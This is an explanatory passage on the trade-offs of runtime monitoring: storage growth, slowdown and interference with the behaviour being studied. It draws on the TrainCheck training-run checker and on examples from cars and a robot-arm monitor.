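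Storage can grow just as fast. When Jiang and colleagues recorded a small training run on two processors, each step produced about 50 MB of data, which would be 5 TB over 100,000 steps. To save space, TrainCheck stores a short fingerprint of each large array instead of its contents. The fingerprints can show that two copies differ, but not by how much. A car could keep only the last 30 seconds of values and save them permanently when a check fails, though engineers would have no record of errors that no check detected.

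Recording also takes time. When TrainCheck recorded only what 100 selected rules needed, it typically slowed training by less than 2%, but the most affected small test program took 1.6 times as long. The robot-arm monitor added 0.43 milliseconds to 50-millisecond steps. Delay matters most for an enforcing monitor because it must intervene in time, and a car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 m in a tenth of a second. An observing monitor can often process its records later.

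Recording can also change the behaviour that engineers want to study. TrainCheck interferes with tools that compile a program into faster code as the program runs, so it can't examine that faster code. In a driving system, extra logging could delay a message enough to hide a timing fault or create one. Engineers can compare runs with and without recording, but the difference may be too small or too rare to notice. Leaving a small amount of recording on permanently is often safer, because engineers then test the same system that people use.
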